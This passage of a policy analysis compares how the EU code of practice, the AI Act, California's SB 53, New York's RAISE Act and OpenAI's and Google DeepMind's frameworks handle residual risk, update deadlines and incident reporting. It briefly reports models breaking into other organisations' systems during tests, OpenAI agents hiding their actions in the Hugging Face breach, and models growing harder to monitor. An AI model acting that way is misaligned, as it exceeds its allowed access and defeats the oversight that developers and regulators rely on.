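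Under Measure 4.1, a developer must define measurable tiers for each main risk, based on what a model can do, with at least one tier higher than the model has reached. The developer must also leave a safety margin, because the model may improve after the assessment, the tests may have missed some of its ability, and safeguards may be "circumvented, deactivated, or subverted". The code requires the margin to be "appropriate" but doesn't specify its size.

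A margin runs out sooner when the model improves faster, as with the hypothetical model that used up a year's allowances in six months. A developer should therefore set the margin and the date of the next test together, though the code doesn't require this.

Measure 7.2 is the closest equivalent to the hospital's acceptance record. The developer must use the *model report* it gives to the EU's AI Office to justify why the risks are acceptable and to list the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which that justification would no longer hold. Unlike the tiers, these conditions don't have to be measurable, so a developer could probably comply by writing "a significant change in the threat landscape".

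Measure 7.6 then requires an update when the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the justification. The code's examples include a listed condition coming true, changes in the model's abilities or use, serious incidents and near misses (including those involving similar models), and new evidence that the original tests were misleading.

The deadlines vary a good deal:

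| Event | Deadline | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| The developer releases a model | The AI Office gets the report by release, or up to 15 business days later if it accepts an interim report | 7.7 |
| The developer's own change undermines the justification | It finishes a new assessment and report before releasing the change | 7.6 |
| Something else undermines the justification | It updates the report within "a reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware | 7.6 |
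| No known problem, but the model is among the developer's most capable on the market | It sends an updated report at least every six months, with exceptions | 7.6 |
| The developer confirms an update | The AI Office gets it within five business days | 7.7 |
| A serious incident involves the model | It sends a first report within 2 to 15 days of learning of the model's involvement | 9.3 |

Developers have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. They must then send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

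Anthropic's missing bioweapon filters would be a hard case under these rules. Reviewers found no concerning misuse, so the gap was probably not a serious incident, which would have a deadline of days. It may still have undermined the justification for the affected models, in which case the looser standard of "a reasonable amount of time" would apply. Anthropic made the gap public about four months after closing it. It may have told the AI Office sooner, but model reports are confidential, and developers must publish summaries only when necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

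The six-monthly report is a useful backstop because it is due even if nobody has noticed a problem. But a developer can skip it if the model's capabilities, propensities (what it tends to do) and affordances (roughly what its tools and setting allow) haven't changed. A condition about something else, such as how many experts review the model's safety work, could fail while the exemption still applied. The developer would then have to update the report only if it noticed.

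If the risks are no longer acceptable, or soon won't be, Measure 4.2 requires the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary", add safeguards and repeat the assessment. Unlike a reactor licence, the measure doesn't make shutdown automatic. Measure 8.1 requires the developer to assign responsibility for managing the risks. The simplest way to comply is to make particular executives responsible and have another executive, who doesn't run research or products, monitor how well they do it.

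### Enforcement since August 2026

The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. The AI Office can demand documents (Article 91 of the Act), evaluate models (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101), according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains.

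The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for developers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In October the Commission sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, in which their models broke into other organisations' systems. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. These are sensible checks on whether an earlier justification still holds, although a developer with a good model report should have answered most of the questions already.

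Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. The investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. Officially, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies.

One dispute is whether the AI Act applies at all, since it exempts research and the models escaped during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised this doubt in October. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, Stanciuc reports. The code supports that view to some extent, because its signatories recognise that they should assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development. But a voluntary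 code can't extend the Act to exempt activities. If the exemption covers escapes during testing, the rules for released models would still apply, but the AI Office would have much less power over testing, where the summer's lapses occurred.

Another problem is capacity. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter had wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100. Several civil society groups point out in an open letter, described by Uuk, that the most demanding obligations rest on developers' own declarations, and they want the EU to be able to verify them. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped to write the Act, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face from a company blog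 post. However, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to a report that OpenAI had notified the EU under the Act.

### Residual risk in high-risk systems

Article 9 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to reduce its risks until the provider can judge the residual risk from each hazard, and the system's overall residual risk, to be acceptable. The provider must also test the system against measures and thresholds that it chose beforehand. The Act defines high-risk systems mainly by their use, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples such as scoring exams, sorting job applications and assisting in robotic surgery.

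Article 9 is not yet in force. According to 高, the EU has postponed the rules for standalone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and those for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028.

The Act will require providers to manage risk continuously, with regular reviews that use data from the system's actual use. It doesn't define "regular", and it doesn't require providers to list the conditions that would invalidate the judgement that the risks are acceptable. A substantial modification will require a new conformity assessment, in which the provider shows that its system meets the rules. Changes that the provider planned and had assessed at the start don't count as substantial modifications, an exception similar to the FDA's predetermined change control plans.

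If the hospital were in the EU, its vendor's urgent-message filter might count as emergency patient triage, which is on the high-risk list. If the filter then stopped meeting the requirements, the vendor would have to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and tell the hospital where applicable. The duty to tell the hospital is unusual and valuable. Under the code of practice, a developer reports to the AI Office, and the hospital might not hear about the problem.

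From 2 December 2027, some organisations that use high-risk AI must also assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before they start using a system, and update the assessment if relevant elements change. Uuk reports that the Commission is collecting comments on a draft template until 15 January 2027. A well-designed template could include a question for the hospital about who will notice such a change.

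### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers (those with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with over 10²⁶ operations) to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The act defines these as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Developers must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

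SB 53 also requires a developer to publish a transparency report, including a summary of its risk assessment, before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The developer decides what "substantially modified" means, but must explain in the framework how it decides. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule.

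Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to that office, or 24 hours to alert an authority if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition of an incident is narrow and mostly covers events in which someone is hurt or killed, or in which a catastrophic risk materialises. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. Anthropic's missing filters would probably not qualify. The Hugging Face breach is more debatable, because *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for British members of parliament, reports that OpenAI's agents took steps to hide what they were doing.

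The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, that is 0.005%, while the EU's 3% would be $600 million. The publicity may matter more than the small fine. Making published promises enforceable also gives developers a reason to keep them vague, because a developer that writes "we will test every month" can break the law by missing a month, which it couldn't do if it had written "we may test from time to time".

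New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It closely follows California's approach but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident after they determine that one has occurred. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The act also creates an AI oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and part of that office's job will be to read what developers publish.

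Neither state requires a developer to list what would make a particular model's approval invalid. The reports on modified models partly make up for this, but they don't help when the model stays the same but a safeguard stops working. An American agency's chief AI officer must certify each year that a waiver for high-impact AI is still valid, and a similar certificate for each deployed frontier model would add little paperwork.

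### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to explain how it meets the EU code and the California law. For its own decisions, it still uses the older Preparedness Framework, which it described in the announcement as "the foundation" for managing the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework contains the clause the EU code requires. When OpenAI accepts a model's residual risk, it documents the justification, including "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". For models covered by the EU Act, it reopens the assessment if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the risks "has been materially undermined". The framework doesn't list these conditions.

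OpenAI commits to less than the code requires on six-monthly updates. The code requires an updated report unless an exception applies, whereas OpenAI says it will "determine whether to update" its report. OpenAI also considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities "have not materially changed", but the code's exception requires the model's propensities and affordances to be unchanged as well. If further training made a model more inclined to deceive people but no more capable, the code would normally require an updated report within six months, and OpenAI's wording might not.

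OpenAI's public framework also gives narrower examples of what would prompt an immediate update. They include a serious incident but not a near miss, and they omit the obvious case where one of the listed conditions has come true. OpenAI may be stricter in practice, since these are only examples and the public framework summarizes a fuller document. Unlike the AI Office, outsiders can't compare the two versions.

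OpenAI does better on the burden of proof. It has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a capability threshold because it couldn't rule that out, even without direct evidence. It also treats the result of a single round of capability testing as the minimum the model can do, since users may find better methods later.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets the capability levels at which the company must have stronger safeguards. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), which compares companies' policies with the EU code, lists version 2 of the framework, from April 2025. Under that version, OpenAI reviews whether safeguards are still sufficient when it has evidence that they aren't working as expected. The framework also covers significant changes to how people can use an existing model, so OpenAI can reconsider an approval even if it hasn't retrained the model.

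Version 2 also lets OpenAI relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. This clause relies on a marginal-risk argument. It would be more balanced if it automatically restored the stricter requirements when the competitor improved its safeguards.

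OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework because most of it dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted its systems. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a model called Astra may have reached the framework's "critical" level for cyberattacks. OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face, because it had assumed the model was less capable than it was, and nobody checked that assumption in time.

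OpenAI has since required monitoring during reinforcement learning for models at least as capable as its earlier Sol model. Since 7 August, it has also monitored Astra whenever the model uses tools. This is a better rule because staff no longer have to predict that a particular model is dangerous before they monitor it. It still depends on a reliable measure of capability, because training a model that seemed slightly weaker than Sol would not require monitoring.

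### Google DeepMind's framework

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (version 3.0, September 2025) is based on *critical capability levels*, at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below each level, so that a warning should come before a model reaches that level. If progress speeds up, the company may test more often or lower the threshold.

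That makes the rate of progress an implicit condition. Suppose a developer sets the alert 10 points below a critical level and tests every six months. This gap is enough if models improve by 15 points a year, because they gain only 7.5 points between tests. If the rate doubles to 30 points, a model just below the alert could pass the critical level by about 5 points before the next test. The developer should monitor the rate of improvement and test sooner if it rises.

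For dangerous misuse, Google DeepMind reviews a safety case before a model's general release and can update it afterwards if monitoring or new knowledge about threats makes that necessary. It aims to share information with government authorities if a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. Under the hospital's record, a failed safeguard would count as a lapse well before the risk became that serious. Because the framework is company policy, Google DeepMind largely decides the timing and consequences, though the EU code and the American laws set some deadlines.

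### British proposals, and whether fixed duties age too quickly

Britain has no law on the safety of frontier AI. According to Rough, Parliament gave ministers new powers in 2026 to make regulations on AI safety, mainly to deal with illegal AI-generated content, but ministers had not used these powers by October. The AI Security Institute tests models with the developers' cooperation.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (House of Commons, 18 November 2026) identifies ten gaps in Britain's oversight of AI. The country has no definition of acceptable risk, no statutory access to models, no independent verification of safety claims, no compulsory incident reporting and no power to halt a deployment. The committee also wants safety evidence before release, stronger controls on internal use and training, extra safeguards for models that can't be recalled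 once their weights are public, clearer liability, and protection for whistleblowers.

The committee argues that government, accountable to Parliament, should ultimately decide which risks society accepts. Under the EU code, by contrast, developers propose their own criteria. The committee thinks Britain may need to combine five approaches: a legal duty to prevent harm, targeted legislation, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention.

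Most of these proposals would help after a release as well as before it. Incident reporting could reveal a lapse, and the power to halt a model would let the government respond. But the ten headings don't include a duty to state what would invalidate a safety claim. Without such a duty, an official with the power to halt a model might still have to argue from scratch about whether anything important had changed.

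AI companies often object that fixed legal duties go out of date too quickly. OpenAI's rewrite of its policy is good evidence for this. The company could change the policy whenever it liked, but the policy still ended up no longer fitting its models, and Parliament would have been slower to update it.

Numerical thresholds in laws become outdated especially easily. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer trained it with more than 10²⁵ operations. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter had about 5 to 15 companies in mind, but they warned that hundreds of models could pass that threshold within a few years. California's limit of 10²⁶ could instead cover too few models. As training becomes more efficient, a developer could use less computation to match a model trained at the limit, and the new model wouldn't legally be a frontier model.

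*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench ineffective rules, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report recommends letting companies design their own risk management, requiring them to disclose the evidence, and giving public bodies the power to verify it. California's SB 53 follows this approach and has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. The report also recommends that the state build up its capacity for evaluation and ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

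The approach works only if someone verifies the claims. A developer that writes its own conditions may choose ones that are easy to meet or impossible to measure. Anthropic published a list of thirteen claims that its safety argument depended on, then later replaced the list with a paragraph. A disclosure law alone might not prevent such a change. Verifiers also need staff, and AI companies can pay more than they can. One of Carnegie's writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

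The objection is much weaker against procedural duties. A requirement to list what would invalidate an approval, name the person who checks each item and report a failure within five days doesn't mention any test or technology that could become obsolete. Legislators could write those duties into law and let a regulator update the numbers. The experts who drafted the EU code recommended a review about every two years, with emergency updates in exceptional cases, and California's technology department is to recommend changes to the law's definitions every year from 2027. A developer could still propose its own test for a new kind of model, but it would have to state the result that would make it withdraw the model.

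| Instrument | Must the conditions be stated? | Must someone check at set intervals? | Who must be told of a lapse? | What follows? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Yes, in a confidential report | Partly: a new report every six months, with exceptions | The AI Office, within days for serious incidents and a "reasonable" time otherwise | New assessment, then restriction, withdrawal or recall as necessary |
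| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Partly: thresholds for tests | Regular reviews, with no fixed interval | Authorities for serious risks or incidents, and deployers where applicable | Correction, withdrawal, disabling or recall, and possible fines |
| California's SB 53 | Partly: what triggers a framework update, and what counts as a substantial modification | Framework yearly, internal-use risks normally every three months | The Office of Emergency Services, only for critical incidents | Up to $1 million per violation, but no automatic restriction |
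| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much as in California | Much as in California | The state, within 72 hours for covered incidents | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, but no automatic restriction |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Yes, but OpenAI doesn't publish them there | Every six months, OpenAI decides whether to update | Authorities, as the law requires | New assessment and more safeguards if the risk is too high |
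| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Partly: capability thresholds and required safeguards | No fixed interval for each approval | Internal reviewers | Review of safeguards |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0 | Partly: capability levels and alert thresholds | Repeated tests, at intervals the company can change | Governments, if the unmitigated risk is serious enough | Possible update to the safety case and safeguards |
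| Britain at present | No | No | Nobody, under any frontier AI law | Voluntary action by the developer |
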